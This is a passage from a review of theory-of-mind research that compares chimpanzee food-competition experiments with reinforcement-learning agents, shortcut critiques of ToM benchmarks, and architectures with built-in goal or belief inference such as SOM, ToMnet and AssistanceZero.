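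Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli also criticised the original scoring. Two experimenters had agreed after each trial which piece of food the subordinate was heading for, without video or an independent observer. Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli found that their own animals often walked straight over a piece of food on the way to the rival's door, which the original method could have counted as a choice. They did not find the preference themselves, but according to *Vicarious representation*, a later review of social cognition, other researchers have since replicated the original result with sufficient controls.

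Hare, Call and Tomasello (2001), in *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?*, asked whether subordinates also keep track of what a dominant saw earlier. In every condition, a single piece of fruit now lay behind one of two cloth barriers, on the subordinate's side. The dominant could not see it at the moment of choice, so a rule about what lies in the open could not help the subordinate. The subordinate always watched the whole procedure. In some trials, the dominant either watched the experimenters hide the fruit or was behind a closed door and missed it. In others, the experimenters hid the fruit while the dominant watched, then moved it to the other barrier, either in the dominant's view or while the dominant's door was closed.

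Nine subordinates took part, in 33 pairings with 16 trials each. They obtained more food when the dominant had not seen the food being hidden, and also when it had seen the food hidden but not moved afterwards. They did no better in later sessions than in earlier ones, which is evidence against their having learned a trick during the experiment. In a second experiment, the team sometimes replaced the dominant that had watched with one that had not, and the subordinates adjusted to the change. In a third, subordinates chose between two hidden pieces, only one of which the dominant had seen hidden, and they showed no consistent preference. Hare and colleagues attributed this failure to the change in the competition.

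Povinelli and Vonk explain each of these conditions with a behavioural rule. If a dominant was present and facing the food when it was put where it now lies, that dominant will probably go after it, and otherwise it probably won't. This covers the fruit that was moved while the dominant's door was closed. It also covers the replacement, since the new dominant was not there when the experimenters hid the food. To follow the rule, an animal must remember what happened and keep track of individuals, but it doesn't need the idea that a dominant knows anything. Povinelli and Vonk expect that further controls could be explained the same way: "Control will chase control with no end in sight". They recommend tests in which an animal must apply its own experience to somebody else. Andrews, in *Chimpanzee Theory of Mind*, replies that their objection also applies to the experiment they propose.

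The main reply, from Tomasello and Call (2006) in *Do chimpanzees know what others see*, is that each behavioural rule explains only part of the evidence, so the set of rules looks ad hoc, and that there is rarely any sign that the animals had the experience needed to learn them. The first objection is weaker than it looks for the 2001 experiments, where one rule explains the results fairly well across the conditions. The second is harder to answer, because nobody had trained these chimpanzees on the task. But it is much weaker for a reinforcement learning agent, whose training provides exactly the experience needed to learn such a rule.

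### A subordinate trained by reward

In *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Labash, Aru and colleagues (2020) recreated the food competition for trained agents in a grid world. The learning agent plays the subordinate. A dominant, which doesn't learn, and one piece of food each appear at a random place within the same five-by-five area. The subordinate receives 1,000 points for eating food that the dominant cannot see and loses 1,000 if the dominant can see the food. This penalty stands in for the punishment a real dominant might inflict. The subordinate also loses a tenth of a point at every time step. An episode ends when the subordinate eats the food or after 100 steps.

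Each agent sees everything in the half of the world in front of it. When the subordinate turns, it may lose sight of the dominant, so its network includes a recurrent layer of 128 units. The team trained each agent for 20 million steps, with more than 20,000 possible starting arrangements. Judging the dominant's view correctly affected the reward only through the food.

They then tested each trained agent on every allowed starting arrangement. The best agent took the food in 93.38% of the cases where the dominant could not see it, and left it alone in 99.3% of the cases where the dominant could. This agent perceived the world from its own viewpoint and moved relative to the way it was facing. Agents with a map-like view, or with moves defined by compass direction, learned the task much worse.

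The agent's-eye view helped in the full task because it made steering simple, since an agent with food in front of it only had to go forward. It didn't make it easier to judge what the dominant saw. In a separate experiment, Labash and colleagues used the correct answers to train networks only to classify whether the food was visible to the dominant. Accuracy exceeded 90% after four passes through the data with the map-like view, but reached only about 83% after twenty with the agent's-eye view. Success at the food task therefore depended on navigation as well as any grasp of the dominant's perspective.

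The team also trained linear probes on each layer to detect whether the dominant could see the food. The probes succeeded for three of the four types of agent, and their accuracy rose through the layers before falling slightly near the output. This does not establish that the agents represent what the dominant sees. The world contained no obstacles and the dominant's field of view covered half of it, so a dominant facing east sees the food unless the food is farther west than the dominant, and likewise for the other three directions. "The dominant sees the food" and "the food is not behind the dominant" are therefore true in exactly the same arrangements, and a probe trained to detect one also detects the other.

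Labash and colleagues acknowledge that their agents could decide from the dominant's orientation and the food's position, and that the original experiments used obstacles. They also note that children and chimpanzees pass simple perspective-taking tests without training on them. They therefore describe their agents as reaching only "level 0", meaning that the agents behave as if they knew what another can see, but only after extensive training on the same task.

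A closer copy of the 2001 experiments would include doors and moving food. Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues (2021), in *Social Cognition Paradigms ex Machinas*, designed grid-world versions of those conditions for a test collection that was still under construction. To solve them, an agent would need to remember what the dominant had been facing earlier, not just see the current positions, but it could still do so with Povinelli and Vonk's rule.

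### A possible shortcut for each task

*Mind the Gap* (Aru, Labash and colleagues, 2022) extended this criticism to all deep learning research on theory of mind. Three of its four authors had worked on both the food-competition agent and the landmark study, so they were also criticising their own experiments. They argue that no task unequivocally requires theory of mind. Researchers choose tasks that people would solve by thinking about other minds, but training only pushes an agent to increase its reward, by whatever method works. Networks that recognise objects in photographs sometimes rely on the background instead of the object. Aru and colleagues expect such shortcuts to be even more common when training does not directly reward inferring another agent's hidden state.

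They list five tasks, each with the ability it was meant to show and a rule that might also solve it.

| Task | Intended ability | Possible shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid food that a dominant agent can see | Taking the dominant's perspective | Combine the agents' positions and orientations with the food's position |
| Predict where an agent will go in a false-belief test | Telling apart the internal states of the observed agents | Use positions and distances between things in the scene |
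| Cooperate or defect in a repeated game | Predicting the other player's policy | Repeat the other player's last move (tit-for-tat) |
| Cover three landmarks with three agents | Learning which landmarks the others intend to cover | Use the starting layout of agents and landmarks |
| Give hints in the card game Hanabi | Forming beliefs about other players' beliefs | Exploit statistical regularities in the game |

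Aru and colleagues offer these as possible shortcuts and say they are not claiming that the agents used them. The list makes a high score weaker evidence of a theory of mind, but it does not show what any particular network learned.

The suggestions also differ in strength. The shortcut for the food task is fully specified and certain to work. For Hanabi, "statistical regularities" could cover almost anything, including regularities in what players believe, so there is no definite rule to test. Tit-for-tat is a definite rule, but it keeps cooperating with an opponent who always cooperates, even though defecting would earn more. It therefore could not explain agents like those that Weis and colleagues trained, which learned to switch to the most rewarding reply to each opponent. A sceptic would need a richer rule to explain them, perhaps one that counts how often the opponent cooperates after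 each kind of move.

In the landmark task, agents may be able to choose their landmarks from the starting layout alone. Suppose everything lies on a line, with agents at 0, 3 and 9 metres and landmarks at 2, 5 and 10. If each agent went to its nearest landmark, the first two would collide at 2. If they instead take the landmarks in the same left-to-right order as their own positions, they cover all three without getting in one another's way, and travel the shortest total distance, 5 metres. Every agent can see where everyone is, so each can work out its own landmark without considering what the others are trying to do. If they all follow this rule, they never change order, so each agent's landmark stays the same throughout the episode. In two dimensions the pairing takes more calculation, but agents could still choose the one with the shortest total distance, or learn an approximation to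 it.

This would fit the Tartu team's probe results, which were better than chance before any agent had moved. Accuracy would rise later because an agent close to its landmark is easy to match with it. An agent that works out the whole pairing does seem to represent where its partners will go, but it predicts their destinations from everyone's positions, not from their movement. If the middle agent in the example set off towards the wrong landmark, the prediction would not change until that agent passed one of the others.

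Aru and colleagues also do not think that a harder game will necessarily solve the problem, since every fixed task has its own regularities. They would prefer that researchers train agents in open-ended environments with many different tasks, and then examine what the agents' networks represent.

### When the rule and the inference are the same function

The examples so far treat a shortcut as a cheap substitute for inference. In the corridor, the problem goes deeper. With β at 0.5, each step to the right multiplied the odds on the right-hand goal by e. For any β the factor is e^2β, and taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. With equal priors,

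log-odds on the right-hand goal = 2β × (steps right − steps left)

The quantity in brackets is the net step count. When β is 0.5, the log-odds equal this count, so an agent that performs Bayesian inference computes the same number as an agent that counts steps.

Every decision that depends on the posterior can therefore be restated in terms of steps. For example, the job in the middle of the workshop was worth passing up only when the agent was more than 80% sure of its partner's goal (log-odds above 1.39). An agent that only counts steps gets the same result by following the rule "go to the opposite station once the partner is at least two steps to one side, and otherwise take the middle job". Knowledge of the partner's habits changes the starting log-odds but not what each step adds, so it only changes the threshold number of steps.

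In the corridor, the two descriptions refer to the same calculation, so neither watching the agent for longer nor looking inside it would help to decide between them. The log-odds are the step count multiplied by a constant, so a linear probe that finds one has found the other, and an experimenter who overwrote the count in the agent's memory would also overwrite the posterior. Povinelli and Vonk imagined two systems, one for behaviour and another that interprets it, and asked whether chimpanzees have the second, but the agent in the corridor has no separate second system to look for.

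Counting steps and inferring goals give different results once something else changes how much a step reveals. If the partner is erratic, with β at 0.1, three net steps to the right raise the probability of the right-hand goal only to 0.65. An agent that still treats those steps as nearly conclusive is counting, while one that becomes more cautious has taken the partner's reliability into account. A sceptic can extend the rule so that the agent gives less weight to the steps of erratic partners, and can add clauses for walls and for partners who fetch tools on the way. But a rule that weighs each step by how likely it would be under each goal, whatever the partner and the room are like, is inverse planning. The sceptical explanation therefore differs from goal inference only if its rule is simpler than that.

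### Shortcuts in tests for language models

Written tests of theory of mind, which ask what characters in short stories believe or want, show how simple such a rule can be. In *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) became suspicious of a test called Hi-ToM when a language model they had trained did better on its harder questions than on its easier ones. The model scored 89.5% on the easier questions, which ask what one character thinks, or thinks that another thinks. It scored over 95% on the harder ones, which add further layers, such as where Nathan thinks that Emma thinks that Jack thinks the beans are. Its written reasoning on these harder questions was often incoherent.

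They found a rule that explains the pattern. It answers with the object's location at the moment the outermost character, Nathan in this case, leaves the scene, and ignores everybody else. The rule alone scores 95% on the whole test and 99% on the questions with three or four layers, so a model can get nearly everything right without tracking what Emma thinks about Jack.

Zhong and colleagues then audited eight popular datasets. They asked a language model to propose shortcut rules from a small sample of each dataset and accepted a rule if it beat the baseline by at least 20 percentage points on held-out questions. The baseline was either random guessing or always giving the most common answer, whichever scored higher. They also checked for superficial links between wording and correct answers. Four of the eight datasets had shortcuts.

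Training a 7-billion-parameter model on one of these four, ExploreToM, raised its score on that dataset from 62.0% to between 94% and 96%, but lowered its score on Hi-ToM from 43.6% to between 34% and 35%. The Hi-ToM score fell whether the model learned directly from the correct answers or through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. On the four datasets without detected shortcuts, reinforcement learning with written reasoning gave better results than learning directly from the answers, and the improvement carried over better to unfamiliar questions.

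The same kind of reward thus produced a narrow skill on one dataset and a broader one on others. This supports Aru and colleagues' warning about narrow tasks, but it is also consistent with the view that reward can teach inference when shortcuts don't work. This kind of audit can only show that a dataset can't be solved by the rules it tests, whether a person or a model proposed them.

Zhong and colleagues also found that questions about intentions were less prone to shortcuts than questions about beliefs that can be answered by tracking where things are. Whether this is encouraging for research on goals depends on how the question is posed. In the corridor, an agent can work out the partner's goal by tracking where the partner is.

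### The reply that people use shortcuts too

If using shortcuts disqualified an agent from understanding others, it might disqualify people too. Aru and colleagues point out that adults who are busy with another task fall back on automatic responses, general knowledge and rules of thumb when judging what somebody else thinks. Many psychologists distinguish a fast, inflexible system for tracking others from a flexible one that develops later in childhood. Aru and colleagues therefore count shortcuts as one valid way in which people and animals solve these problems. Although they are sceptics, Povinelli and Vonk similarly suggest that humans added an understanding of mental states to an older system for reading behaviour, and that people may still rely mostly on the older system in everyday dealings.

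This reply does remove an unfair standard. An experienced worker who takes the station farther from a colleague may be acting out of habit, without thinking about the colleague's intentions. It would be odd to require a trained agent doing the same job to consider its partner's intentions before agreeing that it coordinates as people often do.

But that habit isn't why we credit the worker with an understanding of goals. If the colleague walks past the right-hand station towards a fire extinguisher, the worker can see what is happening and abandon the usual rule. An agent trained in the workshop may have only the rule, with nothing to fall back on when it fails. Its successes in ordinary cases would look the same whether or not it understood goals.

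## The view that goal inference has to be built in

Instead of relying on training to produce an estimate of the partner's goal, a designer can give the program a goal variable and a procedure for updating it, and have the agent use the result to help choose its actions. Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, recommend something similar to avoid the shortcuts that worried Aru and colleagues. They train the model of other minds explicitly and use it to help solve the task, rather than "solving a task and hoping it induces a theory of mind".

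In the workshop, an engineer could see that such an agent gives the right-hand station a probability of 0.73 and compare this with where the partner ends up. If the engineer knew that the partner was only going right to fetch a tool, they could change the agent's plan by overwriting this number, without retraining. They could also overwrite it to test counterfactuals, such as whether the agent would still have gone left if it had expected to find the partner there.

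A built-in variable also answers part of the sceptics' argument that an agent's behaviour can't show whether it infers a goal before choosing a response. If a designer has written the inference as a separate step, we know that the step exists, although its result may not represent a goal.

Training on reward depends partly on luck and may never find a way to track the partner's goal, whereas a variable built in by a designer is present in every run. The modest version of the view is that building the variable in is more reliable, and the strong version is that reward alone will fail when there are very many possible goals.

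### Asking what one would have wanted oneself

An agent can guess its partner's goal by asking which goal would have led the agent itself to act that way. Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a method called Self Other-Modeling, or SOM. It is meant for games in which two agents see the whole board but not each other's goals. Each agent has a single policy network f, which takes in the board as seen from the agent's position (s_self), the agent's own goal (z_self) and its estimate of the partner's goal (z̃_other):

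own action probabilities = f(s_self, z_self, z̃_other)

To predict the partner, the agent runs the same network with the same weights, but from the partner's position and with the two goals swapped:

partner's action probabilities = f(s_other, z̃_other, z_self)

The estimate begins with equal weight on every possible goal. Each time the partner moves, the agent adjusts the estimate to make that move more probable, and leaves the network's weights alone:

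z̃_other ← z̃_other + η ∇ log P(partner's move | s_other, z̃_other, z_self)

Here ∇ is the direction in which a small change to the estimate most increases the probability of the observed move, and η, set to 0.1, controls the size of the change. The agent usually repeats this ten times per move, then passes the top-ranked goal in its estimate to its own policy. Ordinary reinforcement learning updates the weights only at the end of the episode. In the workshop, the agent would see its partner step right, find that it would probably have stepped right itself if its goal had been the right-hand station, and shift its estimate toward that station.

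This is a form of inverse planning in which the agent's own policy supplies the probability of each action given a goal. It is cruder than the formula in that the policy receives only the most likely goal, not its probability. That input would be the same at a probability of 0.73 as at 0.95, so it couldn't help an agent decide when to take the safe job in the middle of the room. The swap also puts the agent's true goal where the partner's guess about that goal belongs, so the agent can only model a partner that has guessed correctly.

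Raileanu and colleagues tested SOM on three games. In the coin game, a grid holds four coins in each of three colours, and each agent privately receives one colour as its goal. Both agents earn the same reward, which counts the coins that either has collected:

R = (coins of one agent's colour)² + (coins of the other's colour)² − (coins of the third colour)²

An agent therefore gains by collecting its partner's colour, but only if it can tell which of the other two colours that is. Agents using SOM collected clearly more of the partner's colour than of the third, though still fewer than of their own. Three other kinds of agent, trained on the same reward, collected the partner's colour no more often than the third. One of these had no model of its partner, and the other two also learned to predict the partner's next move, which they did correctly about half the time.

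This result counts against the view that task reward is enough for agents to learn to infer goals. These agents' policies all had memory, and their reward depended on the partner's goal, so they had the means and the incentive to infer it. Five runs with one training algorithm can't show that such agents would never do so, but these ones evidently predicted the partner's moves without inferring its goal.

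In the competitive recipe game, two agents need some of the same scarce items, and only one can finish its recipe. SOM won about 75 to 80% of games against each of the three alternatives, but lost by a wide margin to an agent that was given SOM's recipe. In the door game, one agent can reach its goal only while the other stands on the matching switch, so one of them has to set its own goal aside and work out its partner's. SOM did only slightly better in this game than the agents that predicted moves. Raileanu and colleagues explain that an agent can't use its own policy to infer the goal of a partner in a given role until it has learned to play that role itself.

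Across the three games, the estimate settled on the right goal and stayed there in roughly 60 to 80% of episodes. In the coin and recipe games, it did so within five steps in four out of five of those episodes.

SOM trains only on the partner's visible moves and the task reward, so it needs no goal labels, though its designers do supply the list of possible goals. The partner doesn't strictly have to be rational, but it does have to behave as the agent would. The goal of a partner that wastes steps in the same way as the agent may therefore be easier to infer than that of a sensible partner with different habits. In the coin and door games, the partners had learned by the same method, and Raileanu and colleagues left unfamiliar partners and partners unlike the agent to future work.

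Even with the built-in slot, goal inference still depends on training. At first the agent's own policy hardly responds to its goal, so the agent can infer almost nothing from the partner's moves. In the coin game, agents began to favour the partner's colour only around the time the accuracy of their estimates levelled off, near 75%.

*Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues, 2025) gives an agent a separate model of its partner's beliefs and goals, so the agent doesn't have to assume that the partner is similar to itself. In one task, two agents had to swap corners on a three-by-three grid without meeting in the middle. Two ordinary planners collided and got stuck, while an agent with a model of its partner went round. But that agent had to choose its route on the first move, before it had seen its partner move. Its prediction therefore came from what the designers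 had specified about the partner's goal, not from the partner's movement.

### An observer that learns what others are like

The alternative to assuming a likeness is to learn from examples how others behave. ToMnet, the observer that Rabinowitz and colleagues built, consists of three networks trained together. A character network reads several of an agent's past episodes, turns each into a list of numbers, and adds the lists up:

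e_char = Σ f(past episode)

A mental-state network takes the current episode so far, together with e_char, and produces a second list, e_mental. A prediction network then combines both lists with the current state of the grid to predict the agent's next action, the object it will end up taking and the squares it will visit. Training compares these predictions with what the agent actually does, so it needs no labels for goals or beliefs. It also does nothing to make e_mental a mental state. The name reflects the network's use of the current episode and what the designers hoped it would extract.

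Even so, ToMnet's predictions show some of the subtlety of inverse planning, because they depend on how far an agent walked as well as which object it took. In one experiment, each agent preferred one of four objects, but a fifth of the agents were also penalized heavily for each step and usually took whatever was nearest. After watching an agent make a long trip to an object, ToMnet predicted that it would go for the same object again from anywhere in a new grid. If the agent had taken the nearest object, ToMnet predicted that it would again take something close by.

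ToMnet has no built-in assumption that agents are rational. It learned to predict agents that couldn't see the grid, and others that could see but had no memory. It sorted this second group into agents that followed walls on the left and those that followed them on the right, a difference its designers had not known about. But it needs training on the relevant kind of agent. When Rabinowitz and colleagues trained it on one population of randomly moving agents and tested it on another, its predictions got worse.

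Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Theory of Mind via Dynamic Traits Attribution*, measured how much that experience matters. Their simulated actors look for a key and a door of a favourite colour, and during training they signal to the observer whether they are searching, walking to something or picking something up. Some actors search at random, while others guess where the object is and go to check. When ToMnet trained on all 32 types of actor mixed together, it correctly identified the intentions of the random searchers 88% of the time, compared with 76% for the actors that guess. It predicted the random searchers' next action only 39% of the time. An observer can therefore identify the intention of an actor whose steps are erratic, provided it has learned what erratic searching looks like.

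Accuracy dropped sharply when the types arrived one after another, as they might in ordinary life. For the random searchers, ToMnet's accuracy fell from 88% to 53% or 37%, depending on the order. Nguyen and colleagues' own design uses an actor's past behaviour to set some of the prediction network's weights. Its accuracy was higher but also fell, from 91% to 56% or 47%. A network with separate places for character and mental state therefore still depends on the right training.

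ToMnet's best-known result is on a version of the Sally–Anne task. Each agent had to touch a star before collecting its favourite object, and could see only the five-by-five area around it. One time in ten, touching the star made the other objects swap places. For the test, the team steered agents past their favourite object to the star and compared what they did with and without a swap. Agents became much less likely to turn back towards the old location if the swap happened in view, but turned back as before if it happened out of view, because they had no information about the change. ToMnet's input showed the whole grid, including the hidden swaps, yet it predicted this pattern for agents that were not in its training data. Its predictions distinguished visible from hidden swaps less sharply than the agents' behaviour did, because it predicted that distant swaps would have some effect.

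The pattern was much the same when ToMnet had seen no swaps in training, so it had not simply memorised what deceived agents do. It might still have learned a rule about distance, such as "changes far from an agent don't affect its next step", which is the kind of shortcut that Aru and colleagues proposed for this task. But the rule would have to be more elaborate to explain a further experiment, in which agents' fields of view varied in size. ToMnet had to work out from past behaviour how far each agent could see, and it adjusted its predictions to match.

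Whichever explanation is right, the result gives only limited support to the case for building in goal inference. Rabinowitz and colleagues warn against crediting the result to anything special in ToMnet's architecture, and think such an ability can arise from watching competent agents whose sight is limited.

To make ToMnet state what an agent believes, Rabinowitz and colleagues had to add labels. They trained the agents to report where each object was, as far as the agents could tell, and trained ToMnet to predict these reports from the agents' behaviour. They note that outside a simulation, an observer would rarely have such direct access to what others believe.

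### Separate outputs for preferences and beliefs

Doering and colleagues use labels throughout, so that each part of their network has a specified job. Their simulated pedestrian first chooses a kind of activity, such as eating or studying. She then picks a place of that kind from among those she believes to be open, and walks there by a nearly shortest route. The network that watches her works backwards through the same steps:

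preferences: π̂ = softmax(W_d z_d + c_d)

beliefs: b̂ = σ(W_b [z_d, z_r] + c_b)

destination: ĝ = softmax(MLP[π̂, b̂, z_τ])

Three separate encoders summarise ten past trips, five recent trips and the current path so far as z_d, z_r and z_τ, respectively. W_d, W_b, c_d and c_b are learned weights. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities that add up to one, σ turns each score into a separate probability that she thinks a given place is open, and MLP is a small neural network. Past trips can influence the predicted destination only through π̂ and b̂, which Doering and colleagues call a bottleneck. Training penalises errors in all three outputs and gives errors about beliefs five times the weight of the others.

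They compared this network with five alternatives. The simplest ranks the 24 places by how often the pedestrian has visited them. Another is inverse planning, which uses her past visits as the prior and assumes she tends to walk towards her goal. The other three are neural networks. One sees only the current path, one also sees past trips, and one receives the same labels as the bottleneck network but can use its summaries of past trips directly. The table shows how often each method's first choice was correct.

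| Method | Familiar pedestrians, half the path | Familiar pedestrians, full path | New pedestrians with new false beliefs, half the path | New pedestrians with new false beliefs, full path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past visits only | 12% | 12% | 14% | 14% |
| Network: current path | 28% | 44% | 28% | 44% |
| Network: current path and past trips | 32% | 46% | 28% | 42% |
| Network: the same, with labels | 32% | 48% | 29% | 45% |
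| Network: labels and bottleneck | 36% | 56% | 38% | 56% |
| Inverse planning | 35% | 93% | 40% | 94% |

Halfway along the path, the bottleneck network matches inverse planning for familiar pedestrians and comes close for new ones. By the end of the path it is far behind, partly because it averages over all the steps, which dilutes the most recent ones. Inverse planning also benefits from a correct assumption about how these pedestrians walk.

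The lead over the other networks is less certain than it appears in the table. In a separate check with five training runs per model, the network with labels but no bottleneck averaged 25% and the one with the bottleneck averaged 20%. So Doering and colleagues don't claim that the bottleneck gives the best predictions. They value it because an experimenter can edit the preferences or beliefs and see how the predicted destination changes.

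Edits to preferences worked well. With half the path visible, the team replaced a pedestrian's estimated preferences with those of someone who wanted only one kind of activity, such as eating. The total probability of places for that activity rose by 34 percentage points on average. It rose by about 15 points with a less extreme replacement, the average of the network's own estimates for people pursuing that activity.

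Edits to beliefs had much smaller effects. The team marked the pedestrian as believing that her true destination was closed and the other places of the same kind were open. In the simulator, a pedestrian never sets out for a place she believes to be closed, so the probability of that destination should have fallen to zero. It fell by 1.5 percentage points for familiar pedestrians and 2.4 for new ones. The alternatives gained about half a percentage point, but not consistently. After the team averaged the results for each pedestrian, so that repeated trips by the same person did not count as independent evidence, only the fall for new pedestrians was clearly distinguishable from chance.

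Part of the problem is that false beliefs were rare. No pedestrian believed that more than five of the 24 places were closed, so marking the alternatives as open usually changed nothing, and the training data had few examples of the beliefs that mattered. The network's belief output was right for about 76% of entries, but marking every place as open would have been right for about 86%. Training gave extra weight to false beliefs, which makes the network predict closures more often than it should. The edit also has less effect as the path reveals the goal. A pedestrian walking straight towards a café looks as if she is going there, whatever the belief output is, and for familiar pedestrians the effect of the edit halved between a quarter and three quarters of the way along the path. The network also has no rule that excludes closed places, so it has to learn from examples how much a closure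 should matter.

Doering and colleagues tested the first explanation by training on simulations in which a pedestrian believed that up to half the places were closed. A score that combines how many closures the network found with how many of its reports were correct rose from 0.39 to 0.52. They also made the same edit in the network and the simulator, let the simulated pedestrian choose again, and compared her choice with the network's. The network's first choice matched hers in only 6 to 22% of cases, and her choice was among its top five in 33 to 47%. Agreement was highest for edits to preferences in the simulations with many false beliefs.

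The method relies on the simulator's labels, a heavier requirement than SOM or the basic version of ToMnet has. For real people, Doering and colleagues suggest substitutes, such as using past destinations as evidence of preferences and route changes after a publicly announced closure as evidence of beliefs. The method also assumes that people walk more or less directly to their goals. Doering and colleagues acknowledge that strongly irrational or deliberately misleading routes would break the link between path and intention, and none of their simulated pedestrians took such routes.

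### Planning around an unknown house

None of these networks had to handle more than a couple of dozen possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) had an assistant help a person build a house in the block-building game Minecraft, without showing the assistant the plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. The person and the assistant share a reward, gaining one point for each correct change to a block and losing one for each wrong change. Researchers call this an assistance game, in which both players share a goal but only one knows what it is.

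The best evidence for the strong version of the view comes from Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments with ordinary reinforcement learning. They used a standard algorithm, PPO, to train an assistant with a memory alongside a simulated person who imitated human builders. The assistant had an incentive to work out the person's plan, but it contributed nothing. Most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to stop placing them. The best of many variants, which had extra training signals to encourage correct placements, built 7% of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues think PPO struggled because it had to learn to predict the plan and to act on its predictions at the same time, from a very noisy reward. The cooks in Overcooked had a far easier problem because their partners varied only in two speeds.

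AssistanceZero separates the two jobs. One recurrent network reads the history of the game and produces four outputs: a policy, an estimate of future reward, a prediction of the person's next action, and a prediction of the plan. This last output gives a probability for each type of block at each position, so the assistant never has to list whole houses. Before acting, the assistant searches through possible futures. It tries out an action of its own, draws a likely action for the person from the third output, and works out the state that would follow. It then calculates the expected reward by averaging over plans:

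expected reward = Σ P(plan | history) × R(state, person's action, assistant's action; plan)

Suppose the assistant is 70% sure that a gap in the wall should hold a wooden block. Placing one earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points on average, so the assistant should do it. If it were only 40% sure, it would lose 0.2 points on average and should wait for more evidence. This calculation uses the assistant's uncertainty, whereas SOM acts only on the most likely goal.

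During training, the policy output learns to imitate the search's choices, and the reward estimate learns from the rewards that follow. The other two outputs learn from the person's actual actions and the true plan. With the same simulated builder, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house and reduced the builder's own actions from 200 to 158.

The labels alone don't explain this improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues also trained PPO to predict the plan, using the same labels. Adding this task to the best PPO variant reduced the share of the house it built from 7% to 3%. The PPO assistants lacked a procedure for using the predictions.

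The assistant's understanding of people came from the simulated builder it trained with. Laidlaw and colleagues tried eight builders. Two had learned to maximise reward, and one of these roughly followed the noisy-choice rule in the inverse planning formula. Both predicted people's actions poorly and built much too efficiently. The noisy one completed 79% of a house in three minutes, while real people completed 25%. Assistants that trained with these two builders did worst when tested with the others. The best assistants trained with builders that combined some planning with imitation of people, based on 18 recorded sessions with five participants. In this case, assuming that people are roughly rational made the assistants worse, and data about how people actually behave corrected the problem.

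Sixteen people then built houses with the assistant and rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an experienced human helper and 1.7 for an assistant that had learned by imitating such a helper. They also needed fewer building actions than when they worked alone. Several were impressed by how it responded to corrections. If the assistant had built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it would remove the rest, so the person could in effect correct its estimate of the plan without changing its program.

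### When a variable is called a belief

Even if an output is labelled "belief" and trained on true beliefs, the rest of the network may not use it as one. The network may get the same information by another route, or may not need it. Oguntola and colleagues address the first possibility. Their policy receives a set of labelled beliefs and an unlabelled summary of everything else the agent has observed. If the summary also contained the information in the beliefs, the policy could ignore the labelled version. They therefore penalize the mutual information between the two, which is zero only when neither reveals anything about the other. They also prevent the task reward from altering the belief output, so that it can't drift away from its label.

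In the test, an adversary had to work out which of two landmarks was the target by watching how other agents moved. Training it to hold labelled beliefs about the target hardly changed its average reward, from −15.3 to −15.2. When it was also rewarded for predicting the other agents' beliefs, the average rose to −14.0. These are early results from one simple game. The penalty stops the unlabelled summary from duplicating the beliefs, but it doesn't make the policy use them. Only editing the beliefs could show whether the policy does.

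Doering and colleagues did make such edits, and some of their other results strengthen the objection. When they removed the belief output and the summary of recent trips that feeds it, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, while removing the preferences reduced accuracy substantially. Shuffling the belief values had almost no effect on the predicted destinations. The inverse planning method in their comparison had no belief variable but made the best predictions on most of the measures in the table.

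They reply that improving accuracy was never the main purpose of the belief output. Without it, no one can query the network about where a pedestrian would go if she thought the café had shut. That is true, but such queries are useful only if the answers are roughly right, and a fall of 1.5 points is not close to the simulator's answer of zero. Their stronger reply is that the output has more influence when the training data contain more false beliefs, which suggests that the weakness is largely in the data. For now, the label fits preferences well but beliefs only partly.

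This objection applies less to SOM because its goal variable gets its meaning from how the agent uses it. The agent estimates its partner's goal by finding the goal that would have made it act as the partner did, then uses that estimate directly to choose its next action. The extra coins it collects of its partner's colour are evidence that its choices depend on the estimate.

AssistanceZero's prediction of the plan also guides its actions while the search is running. But Laidlaw and colleagues found that the trained assistant did just as well when they turned the search off and used only the policy output to choose actions. The prediction was essential for teaching the assistant to help, but with the search off it is a separate output that the policy doesn't read, so overwriting it would not change any block the assistant places.

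## The view that only successful adaptation matters

Laidlaw and colleagues' assistant helped just as well with its search switched off, when it did not use its prediction of the house plan. If the aim is a helpful assistant, it is hard to say what it lacked. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) take this view of theory of mind in general, arguing that researchers should define the ability by the problem it solves, which is adapting to others. For them, whether an agent adapts by using an explicit model of the other agent is only a question of method.

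### Predicting a partner and acting on the prediction

Riemer and colleagues call the ability to predict what others will do literal theory of mind. Functional theory of mind is the ability to adapt to others during an interaction by responding rationally to what they do. They measure the first by the share of correct predictions and the second by regret:

functional regret = Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ)

Here rₜ is the agent's reward at step t, and r*ₜ is the reward that the best possible response to this partner would have earned. Another measure is the regret the agent would have had if it had always made the best response to its own predictions.

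In the workshop with the pillar, the agent that remembers one step and acts on it has a regret of 0.54 points. An agent that predicted its partner's station equally well but chose its own at random would have the same literal score, but it would earn only 1 of a possible 2 points, so its regret would be 1. The extra 0.46 comes from ignoring its own prediction. The first agent still has some regret because a single step is weak evidence. A high regret can therefore mean that the agent had little evidence.

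Some tasks can't test whether an agent is able to adapt to different partners. Riemer and colleagues suggest checking a task by drawing two partners at random and asking how much an agent would lose by giving one partner the best response to the other. In the workshop, with partners equally likely to go left or right, it would lose 1 point on average. In the food competition that Labash and colleagues built, every dominant agent followed the same policy, so the loss would be zero and an agent could succeed without this ability.

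### A partner who always plays rock

The idea came from an experiment with rock, paper, scissors. Each language model played 100 rounds against a partner that made the same move every time. A win scored 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so a player choosing at random would have a regret of about 1 per round. Riemer and colleagues compared the language models with a simple learner that keeps a table of how well each move scores, given both players' moves in the previous round.

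| Player | Correct predictions of the partner | Regret per round if it had acted on its predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table learner | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
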